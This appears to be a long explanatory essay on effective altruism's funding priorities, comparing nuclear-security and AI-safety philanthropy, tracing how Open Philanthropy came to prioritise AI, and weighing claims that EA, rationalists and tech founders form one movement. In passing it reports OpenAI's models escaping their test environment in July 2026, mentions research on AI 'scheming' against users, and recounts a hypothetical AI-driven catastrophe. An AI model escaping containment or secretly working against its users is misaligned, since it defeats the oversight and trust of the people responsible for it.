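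Effective altruists nearly filled the gap. Longview Philanthropy hired Robichaud from Carnegie and a younger grantmaker, Matthew Gentzel. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund planned to supply about $10 million a year, half of what the field lost when MacArthur left. FTX collapsed, and the money never came. Open Philanthropy did not step in because it had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity. Robichaud and Gentzel had about $500,000 to give away in 2023 and less than $1 million in May 2024.

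Founders Pledge approached nuclear risk differently from most nuclear foundations, which have spent most of their money on preventing the first explosion. Ruhl reasons that one large nuclear war would be far worse than several small ones with the same total number of warheads, because it could destroy modern civilisation and cause mass starvation. Donors should therefore care most about keeping a war from growing. He thinks foundations may have ignored what comes after the first explosion for ideological reasons, since planning for a nuclear war can seem like accepting one. He recommends work on problems "right of boom", meaning after that explosion, such as hotlines that would still function during a war and plans for ending it early. This advice follows directly from the three tests, but he admits that nobody knows whether leaders could control a nuclear war once it had started.

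Nuclear funding has recovered somewhat since 2024. Longview Philanthropy is a founding member of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that work together. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. The consortium found more than $68 million worth of proposals promising and gave out $5.4 million, about 8% of that. A second call followed in May 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed 65 times the $5.4 million to AI safety and related work.

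Some nuclear funding now goes to questions about AI. Longview pays for research on how AI-assisted targeting and better missile defences affect deterrence, the threat of retaliation that is meant to keep nuclear states from attacking each other. As early as 2015, Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that nuclear deterrence could become unstable if one country expected another to gain a decisive advantage from AI. He thought such military uses might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. For a donor who agrees with him, the two causes partly overlap.

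### Do effective altruists underrate nuclear war?

Todd's case is mainly that nuclear security is neglected. Philanthropists now give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to each of factory farming, biosecurity and AI safety, but about $30 million to nuclear security, and people with decades of experience in nuclear policy can't find jobs. The danger seems to be growing. Russia reportedly considered using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in autumn 2022, and China is on course to triple its arsenal. Philanthropists also have to pay for some of the work themselves, such as lobbying governments.

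There is a good case for funding work on nuclear risk even for donors who care only about people now alive. Ruhl has estimated that doubling the roughly $32 million that philanthropists spent on nuclear risk in 2021 would save a life for about $1,550, compared with $5,000 for GiveWell's top charities. The estimate depends on guesses about how much policy work reduces the chance of war, so this roughly threefold difference is well within its margin of error.

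Vasco Grilo made the most detailed objection among several replies to Todd on the EA Forum. He put total spending on nuclear risk at about $4 billion a year, mostly from governments, so losing all philanthropic funding would cut it by only about 1%. He also estimated the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, less than a millionth of what the superforecasters' numbers imply. That estimate seems far too confident, given how little anybody knows about nuclear winter. Another commenter observed that preventing nuclear war was a top global priority for decades and that the institutions and ideas from that period still exist, whereas AI safety has no similar base of earlier work.

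Sanjay, of the charity evaluator SoGive, had looked at the same gap in 2020. Most of the experts he consulted wanted donors to replace MacArthur's funding, though several of them worked for groups that needed the money. A minority thought some "creative destruction" might bring in new ideas. Ruhl agreed in part, and thought this made it a good time for a new donor to steer the field back to the problem of war between the great powers.

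Todd did not claim that nuclear work was better than AI safety or think Open Philanthropy was obviously wrong to stay out of it. Open Philanthropy favoured AI because of the size of the stakes. Holden Karnofsky had called AI "something of an outlier in terms of importance" in the organisation's later case for working on AI.

Importance was only one of the three tests, though, and neglect now favours nuclear work if we count only philanthropy. AI safety received about $570 million in 2025, roughly 19 times as much as nuclear security. If the two are equally tractable, the next dollar should go to AI only if AI is more than 19 times as important. Ord's guesses make it 100 times as important, which favours AI. The superforecasters' figures for extinction by 2100 make it five times as important, and even their higher estimate makes it 13 times, so both favour nuclear work. AI safety is expected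 to receive $1.85 billion in 2026, which would raise the threshold to about 60, and only Ord's ratio is above that.

Counting government spending can reverse this result again. Suppose AI is five times as important and governments spend Grilo's figure of $4 billion on nuclear risk. AI is then the better choice if a government dollar does more than about 2% as much good as a philanthropic one at 2025 levels of funding, or more than about 8% at 2026 levels. Few people would value government work that little, but AI companies and governments also fund AI safety, and counting that money would shift the result back towards nuclear work.

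Participants in the 2022 tournament made a similar distinction. When the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both experts and superforecasters gave the most to AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything yet, and the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons. They thought nuclear war deserved more money in total, but that AI was further from getting its share. They gave those answers in 2022, when AI safety had far less money than it has now.

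Todd asked for much less than any of this might justify. He wanted donors to give Longview's two nuclear grantmakers about $3 million a year, which is about 0.5% of what AI safety received in 2025 and a tenth of what philanthropists were spending on nuclear security.

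## Did Musk's warnings change effective altruism's priorities?

When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in March 2015, Musk had been warning about it in public for nine months and had just promised $10 million for AI safety. He could have influenced effective altruists by persuading them that AI was dangerous, paying for work that drew them in, making the subject respectable among scientists, or getting the press to cover it. The best evidence is for the influence of his money. There is almost no evidence that he persuaded effective altruists to put AI ahead of nuclear war.

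Open Philanthropy is the best test case because Holden Karnofsky, who led it, wrote about AI repeatedly between 2010 and 2016. His longest account of how his views changed is Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, from 2016. Much of it can be checked against what he wrote at the time, which matters because people often misjudge what changed their minds, and a professional grantmaker would rather credit careful research than a celebrity's tweet.

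### Karnofsky's doubts, 2007–2012

Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who followed Yudkowsky's work. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky assumed experts had good counterarguments they had not bothered to publish.

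In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money. Four years before Musk's tweet, Karnofsky already thought AI might be very dangerous, and some of his readers wanted to fund work on it, but he doubted that anyone knew how to help.

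In the comments, Karnofsky compared giving to such projects with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises you a colossal reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over your wallet seems like a good bet even if there is only a minute chance that the mugger is honest. Karnofsky was also bothered that the case for such charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people running them.

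Nick Beckstead, who later joined Open Philanthropy, disagreed. He pointed out that voting can be worthwhile even though a voter in a swing state may have only a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. He thought that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a billion.

Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn argued about the Singularity Institute's work by phone in May 2011, with Dario Amodei on the call, and continued by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky thought that people who knew so little about bombs would do better to work on something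 else.

Karnofsky asked why an AI could not report its conclusions and leave people to act on them. Tallinn answered that someone would eventually connect the AI to a simple program that acted on its advice. The program could, for example, repeatedly query the AI for messages to send over the internet that would remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made this question his main objection. He distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one but doesn't drive the car. An agent would work out the best action and then take it. Karnofsky thought tools were much safer and that the institute had ignored them. He also thought the institute's own plan would fail. He put the chance of disaster from switching on an all-powerful AI at more than 90%, even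 if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked a proof that it had the right goals.

Karnofsky concluded in his post that withholding money from the institute was probably better for its mission than giving it more. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, agreed that most of the complaints were either right or ones it had never clearly answered in writing. The post became the most-upvoted article on LessWrong up to then, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. In the same post, Karnofsky called reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and said he planned to investigate it further.

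### Open Philanthropy's view of nuclear war before the tweet

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He came to suspect that their colleagues had no worked-out reasons for dismissing the danger. Many were not interested in it, and some were reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious. In January 2014 his team began a formal inquiry into AI, alongside further meetings with MIRI.

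Five weeks before Musk's tweet, Karnofsky's colleague Alexander Berger listed their team's three leading candidates for funding in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014). In order, they were biosecurity, research on artificially cooling the climate, and AI. Nuclear weapons were not among them. Berger thought they might do as much harm as any of the three, but other donors already gave tens of millions of dollars a year to that field. Apart from climate change, he knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received even $10 million a year from philanthropists.

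The team disagreed about AI. Most academic AI researchers seemed unworried about a rapid loss of control, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other two if it became a priority at all. Karnofsky added a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He suspected that researchers had neglected the problem without good reason, and if so he hoped "to make this cause a priority".

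This is strong evidence that Musk did not turn Open Philanthropy from nuclear war to AI. Its staff already preferred AI to nuclear weapons as a cause before he publicly compared the two. Their reason was that nuclear work had more donors, which is unrelated to which danger is worse. In June 2014, Open Philanthropy had still not decided whether AI would make the final list.

The belief that AI was a greater threat to human survival than nuclear weapons was older still. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median guesses of people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in July 2008.

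| Outcome before 2100 | Superintelligent AI | All nuclear wars |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million dead | 10% | 30% |
| At least 1 billion dead | 5% | 10% |
| Human extinction | 5% | 1% |

The participants thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people, but that AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. The superforecasters gave the same ratio for extinction 14 years later. The survey was informal, and people who attend such a conference are not typical. The participants also gave weapons built with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as AI. The survey is weak evidence about the real odds, but it shows that people around Bostrom ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction six years before Musk did.

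### *Superintelligence*, the open letter and expert opinion

Karnofsky says the reception of *Superintelligence* did most to change his mind. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made MIRI's argument more clearly. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, it received much praise, "including from public figures". Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling. None of the researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

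Musk was very probably one of the public figures, since he recommended the book when it was new. But Karnofsky's account of how he came to believe in the danger contains no other sign of Musk's warnings. Karnofsky wanted to know whether people who understood AI had a rebuttal, and he could not learn that from the praise of someone who made cars and rockets. Musk's tweet may still have helped indirectly by leading more researchers to read the book and respond to it, but nobody has shown that it did.

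Karnofsky also changed his mind because he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Together, these methods seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and they made it hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. In 2012 he had guessed that both problems were unlikely. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on a user's computer, so he was right to reconsider.

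His team had paused its inquiry until FLI's conference in Puerto Rico and sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to attend. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Open Philanthropy saw the open letter as fairly clear evidence that many kinds of experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could begin.

By August, Open Philanthropy was less sure what the signatories believed, and wrote that it did not know how many of them thought loss of control deserved research. It argued that there was reason for concern either way. If they did think so, their opinion counted, but if not, they had signed without much thought, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so.

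The signatures on the letter don't support an argument that would reach the same conclusion whatever the signatories thought. The letter was better evidence for the narrower point that AI researchers had no strong rebuttal. If they had one, it should have come up at the conference or in the months of debate about the book. Karnofsky interpreted events this way in 2016, when he said he had never taken the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom.

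The letter got its legitimacy from the researchers who signed it rather than from Musk, who himself pointed to their agreement when he announced his gift. His grants probably did more than his warnings to make the subject normal in universities, because they gave academics a reason to apply. But the grants came too late to explain why Karnofsky began taking AI more seriously in 2013 and 2014.

### What Musk's money changed

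Effective altruists look for neglected causes, so Musk's $10 million gift was a reason for them to put their own money elsewhere. Karnofsky worried that "the developments that had convinced me had convinced others as well", and that AI might stop being a good cause just as he saw the case for it.

But the gift also gave Karnofsky's staff something to work on. They helped judge and pay for FLI's competition, then hired one of its organisers, Daniel Dewey, to survey the whole field. Karnofsky says the competition, Dewey's survey and a change in his own view of how soon very powerful AI might arrive all made the cause more appealing that year. The competition would not have happened without Musk, and it probably helped bring Dewey to Open Philanthropy.

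The evidence is stronger for this channel than for the others because documents from the time record the people, dates and sums involved. The effect was limited. In early 2014, Open Philanthropy set a target of choosing causes by the end of that year, and it missed the target by about a month. Musk's money therefore probably did not determine when Open Philanthropy chose AI, but it made the following year much more productive.

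Karnofsky made his full case for prioritizing AI in May 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for systems that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

Karnofsky based this estimate mainly on long technical discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three young researchers he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He knew they were not a representative sample. He also considered the opposing view of Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, who had compared working to stop AI turning evil with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some kinds of AI, but he found no systematic argument for expecting such long delays.

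In a companion post, Open Philanthropy set out the case under its usual headings of importance, neglectedness and tractability. The section on importance covers misuse, such as a dictator using AI to gain power, and accidents, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. It does not cite Musk's warnings as evidence of danger.

Karnofsky cited Musk in arguing that AI risk was neglected. He wrote that Musk, the majority funder of FLI's programme, was now "focusing his time and effort (along with significant funding) on OpenAI". Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on a similar scale who was focused on the risks. In effect, Musk strengthened the case for prioritising AI risk in 2015 by funding FLI's competition, and in 2016 by shifting his focus to OpenAI, which left the risks more neglected.

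Karnofsky also sought out sceptics. His team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25, about three quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior people in company laboratories. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the risks of AI. The conversations made the team slightly more confident in its plans and probably influenced it more than anything a celebrity said.

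These documents record Karnofsky's thinking, but the money belonged to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who may have had other reasons for agreeing. Musk could have impressed them more than he impressed Karnofsky. However, they left most such choices to the staff, who had begun investigating AI before Musk's tweet.

### Did publicity help?

Musk made the danger of AI better known. Fortune (2015) opened an article on FLI's grants by saying that Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates all feared AI. The strongest contemporary statement of his influence is in an article about philanthropy. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes AI risk as "something of an obsession" among effective altruists that gained more mainstream attention when Musk and Hawking spoke up.

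That supports the view that Musk and Hawking made the subject respectable to outsiders, and implies that effective altruists were preoccupied with AI before either man spoke. The article adds that Open Philanthropy's funding of FLI helped win Karnofsky over. But Karnofsky says he was convinced that the danger was real by early 2015, some months before that grant, so the grant can at most have strengthened his view.

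Karnofsky wrote in the 2016 case for AI that efforts to raise the profile of the risk had contributed "to some degree" to inaccurate portrayals in the media. He warned that these portrayals could lead governments to regulate too early and make AI researchers who opposed regulation hostile to the whole subject. He did not name Musk, but Musk was by then the best-known person warning about AI, and his talk of *The Terminator* and of summoning a demon had produced many of the headlines.

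Musk and Karnofsky also disagreed about regulation. Musk had leaned towards regulatory oversight since 2014, whereas Karnofsky thought in 2016 that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because existing systems did a lot of good and posed few risks. That year the movement's largest funder worried that regulation, Musk's main proposal, might come too soon, which suggests that he was not setting the movement's priorities.

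Musk also failed to convince the public that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. When pollsters asked Americans in 2023 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and about 17% AI or robots. The publicity from his warnings may still have brought the movement recruits and donors, but nobody has counted how many effective altruists first took an interest in AI because of him.

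### Did opinion shift after August 2014?

If Musk changed minds, surveys from before and after his tweet should show AI gaining on nuclear war. LessWrong's yearly census is the closest thing to such a test. In 2012, about 1,180 people answered a question about which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Engineered pandemics came first with 23%, while 13.5% chose unfriendly AI and 13.1% chose nuclear war. The *2014 Survey Results*, from the census held a few months after the tweet, put AI and nuclear war at 16% each.

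AI gained two or three points, but nuclear war gained just as much. If respondents had accepted Musk's comparison, AI should have gained more. A rise of that size could also be due to chance, and people chose whether to take part, so the two censuses did not cover the same group.

The test is weak for other reasons. Many LessWrong readers had known Yudkowsky's arguments for years, so they had less to learn from Musk than most people. A few months may also be too short for a warning to change people's views. Finally, respondents had to name the most likely disaster, so someone could choose pandemics and still think that work on AI risk most needed money.

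The surveys of effective altruists are less useful because they began in 2014, so there are no earlier results to compare. Even a clear rise in concern about AI in later years would not show how much Musk contributed, because Open Philanthropy began spending heavily on AI in the same period and AI itself improved quickly.

It is also hard to tell whether Musk influenced the careers advice of 80,000 Hours. According to its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the group has argued since 2016 that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and it now considers the challenges from advanced AI the most pressing in the world. It bases this ranking on the scale and urgency of the problem and on its estimate that only a few thousand people work on the most important parts of it. Musk's tweet and *Superintelligence* appeared two years before the group first made this argument, and Karnofsky's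 case for AI appeared the same year, so any of the three could have prompted it. The group had also been writing about the far future since at least 2013, so it had a reason to care about extinction before Musk's warnings.

### Influence from the movement to Musk

The evidence that Bostrom influenced Musk is much better than the evidence that Musk influenced effective altruists, since Musk's 2014 tweet recommended Bostrom's book. Tallinn, who had tried to persuade Karnofsky in 2011, then paid for the conference where Musk found scientists he could fund.

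This also helps explain why Musk and Open Philanthropy acted within two months of each other. Both had been reading Bostrom and both responded to the conference in Puerto Rico, so they may have reached the same conclusion without either persuading the other.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that AI had once seemed to him "a strange preoccupation of the EA community", but that he now saw it as a major case of the community noticing something important early. He thought the attention AI safety had received was significantly, "though not exclusively", due to effective altruists, which leaves some room for Musk's influence. This change of mind also made Karnofsky more willing to trust effective altruists on other subjects, and Open Philanthropy began to fund the movement's growth, with Beckstead in charge.

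Karnofsky's friends and colleagues are therefore more likely than Musk to have influenced him unduly. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, and the researchers who informed his forecast were close friends. He acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber", but thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. Outsiders may reasonably suspect that it mattered more than he thought, since he had been talking to these people for years.

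If Musk had said nothing in 2014, Open Philanthropy would very probably still have made AI a priority by 2016. Its inquiry was under way, Karnofsky wanted the cause to succeed, and the book and the conference did not depend on Musk. Without his $10 million, its staff would have had no grant competition to join and would probably have taken longer to find academics worth funding. Nuclear weapons would still have been off the list, because Berger had left them off before Musk compared them with AI.

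## Do founders, rationalists and effective altruists form one movement?

Effective altruists, rationalists and the founders who funded their work have advised, hired and sometimes married one another for two decades, so outsiders often treat them as a single movement. Outsiders disagree about what holds it together. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres say its members share an ideology with roots in eugenics. Some journalists, and lately the White House, see a lobby that a few billionaires finance. Sociologists describe several communities that share many members, funders and habits of thought. Anyone who holds one of these views has to explain why these people now fight one another over how fast to build AI and whether America should pay for medicine abroad.

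### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023 as an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to lengthen lives and enlarge human abilities. Extropians and cosmists also want people, or the new kinds of mind they create, to settle space. Singularitarians expect a machine smarter than people fairly soon. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the aim was to find out why artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what human minds can, became a dominant goal in AI.

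Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics in a history that Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Those in the second wave, late in the 20th century, hoped to do so through genetic engineering, with individuals making the choices. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave and link it to the rest of the bundle through people and institutions, which Globaia lists in a digest of their paper. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, led the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Max More started the extropian movement in the late 1980s, and both Yudkowsky and Bostrom joined its mailing list. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and, in 2005, the Future of Humanity Institute, where Toby Ord later worked.

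Gebru and Torres also claim that these groups share a faith in which superintelligence will bring either paradise or the apocalypse. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies their thesis to AI safety, argues that the threat of apocalypse drives believers to build superintelligence first. It also argues that the humanity they hope to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people.

The claim about building AI first fits the history of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI well, since their founders feared the technology and wanted to develop it before someone less careful did.

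The link to eugenics is much weaker. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and nobody concludes that conservationists are eugenicists. Gebru and Torres argue more convincingly that the later groups inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ. That may be true of writers who rank minds by intelligence, but it has little bearing on people who mainly buy mosquito nets.

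In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share unusual assumptions, such as that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan argues that sharing assumptions doesn't make people allies. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would learn something about American politics by noticing that both believed in elections and the right to criticise rulers, but would be wrong to think the two parties were allies.

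Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths among the sick and the starving. Gebru and Torres put the same label on both men. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the most important practical question dividing the two men.

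The thesis also depends on inferring people's beliefs from whom they know. In the 2014 surveys, most LessWrong respondents did not call themselves effective altruists, and effective altruists favoured work on poverty over AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he has never met a cosmist. Globaia cautions that many people linked to these ideologies do not hold all the views, and that the paper is about the ideas behind the race to AGI.

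Torres (2026) is less cautious in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calling effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". The article cites, among other examples, a mansion in Oxfordshire that the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent body bought for $18.5 million. Torres says that most effective altruists learned of the purchase only from one of Torres's tweets. If so, the purchase reflects badly on the leaders, but it is also evidence that members and leaders did not act together.

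### A lobby in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group, and a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the scheme. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

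Open Philanthropy also gave $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in 2023, $15.5 million to RAND, a research organisation that advises the government. With the Horizon money, these grants total about $115 million. Most of it went to Georgetown, where some researchers stress present harms from AI as well as distant ones.

The critics Politico quoted made two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licensing requirements would protect the companies already ahead. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight, said that fellows should not work on laws in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff, sat on Anthropic's board.

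Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organisation was not actively involved in choosing, training or placing fellows. He called the idea that it acted for financial gain "misguided", and said rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies most. Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not screen applicants for their views on AI and now operated independently. He did not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

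The documents give mixed evidence of a single movement. In 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity". In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and effective altruist, sent allies a plan for licensing AI companies. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff. RAND said the plan was not final.

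These facts support Stretton's complaint, because a funder with strong views on a law should not pay the people who help to write it, whatever the funder's motives. They are weaker evidence of a single agenda, because two people with ties to Anthropic disagreed about the main proposal, licensing. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND and had just become an Anthropic trustee, recommended it, but the company's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it in June because it looked like "picking winners".

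Matheny had openly wanted effective altruists in government. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee* (2025) quotes a 2017 speech telling them that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even junior staff could have great influence. An unnamed former defence official told Fox News that Matheny had since deliberately placed people who shared his fear of AI. RAND replied that he wanted a wide range of views and encouraged talented young people to enter public service. Both descriptions could be true. Many political movements urge supporters to take government jobs, and the public can judge the results only if it knows who pays.

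In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She put the total at more than $1 billion. That figure is plausible, since Buterin's gift to FLI would make up about two thirds of it, but FLI spends only a small part of that gift each year. The money had also paid for laboratory research, courses and student fellowships, which are poor ways to change public opinion.

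As evidence that AI safety donors had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what effect the donors had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction that the billionaires talked about. Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and saw enormous potential in AI.

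Fear of extinction from AI became more common in 2026, and events explain this better than grants do. In July OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that its researchers believed AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soon afterwards the pollster David Shor found that 64% of American voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and adds that companies trying to spread such fears for profit would not discourage their own staff from voicing them.

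The government's language also became harsher. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that a White House memo that September called effective altruism "globalist" and cult-like, and that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Effective altruism is an awkward target because it has no leader or spokesman. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP that this was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

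### What researchers found when they studied the communities

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analysed the AI safety field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions to learn how the field formed and how it sustains itself. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrated this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, finds the online forums, takes a job at an AI company and then reads safety research on the same forums.

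This approach shows well how a community recruits and trains people, but it cannot show how many of them agree, because the most committed members write most of the posts and papers. The study is also not wholly independent of the TESCREAL thesis. As Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* shows, both papers appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday, whose editors were concerned about how much the industry's money shapes AI research.

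In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells and AI safety. They combined three earlier projects, which had a total of 177 interviews, then carried out 40 more. They found that people in the movement disagreed about whose welfare matters and how to measure it. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told them that the leaders' turn towards existential risk might feel "out of touch with the rest of the EA community". A fellow of Bostrom's institute hoped that longtermism was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

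Another researcher there called effective altruism "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". The remark is good evidence for Gebru and Torres's argument because it comes from an insider. But others interviewed at the same time give mainly to malaria charities and distrust the enormous numbers used to argue for longtermism.

The interviewees shared a method and the confidence to use it outside their own fields. They ranked causes by importance, neglect and tractability, and trusted clever amateurs to improve on the experts' priorities. "Everybody is self-taught," one said. Taillandier and colleagues compare this with the belief that gifted investors can see the future before others do, which may be why the movement appealed so much to technology founders. Some people in the cultured-meat business liked it much less. One scientist complained of "dogmatic thinking" but welcomed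 the money.

Most of the interviews about AI date from 2016 to 2021, before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a more recent article in the magazine Transformer, describes a field in which researchers often live with, date and fund one another. The magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, according to the article, has given the field more than $205 million since January 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests the leading AI models, began inside a group that Paul Christiano founded. It has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours, and Christiano is married to a Coefficient adviser.

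People who depend on the same funders and friends may copy one another's mistakes. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the enthusiasm for one method of examining AI models "misguided", and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users, to the 1970s experiments that taught apes sign language. The scientists in those experiments hoped to find language and read too much into what the animals did.

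But members of a small community can share funders, forums and vocabulary and still disagree about its central question. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main danger is an AI taking over. Seventeen people are too few to measure opinion across the field, but they are enough to show that such disagreement exists.

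### Accelerationists against people who want to slow AI

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. The name is a play on "effective altruism". One of its founders, who called himself "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as they can, with little government interference. They think the risk of extinction is negligible and that many competing AIs would be safer than a few under state control. Verdon's larger aim for the movement is for civilisation to use ever more energy and spread through the universe.

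That aim is close to what many longtermists hope for, and Torres calls the two visions "more or less identical" on DAIR's page. The resemblance goes back to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which begins by arguing that every year of delay in settling space wastes an immense number of possible lives. That argument alone supports accelerationism, but Bostrom went on to argue that a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a very long delay. Suppose humanity has a billion good years ahead. A ten-year pause then loses one part in 100 million of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than that.

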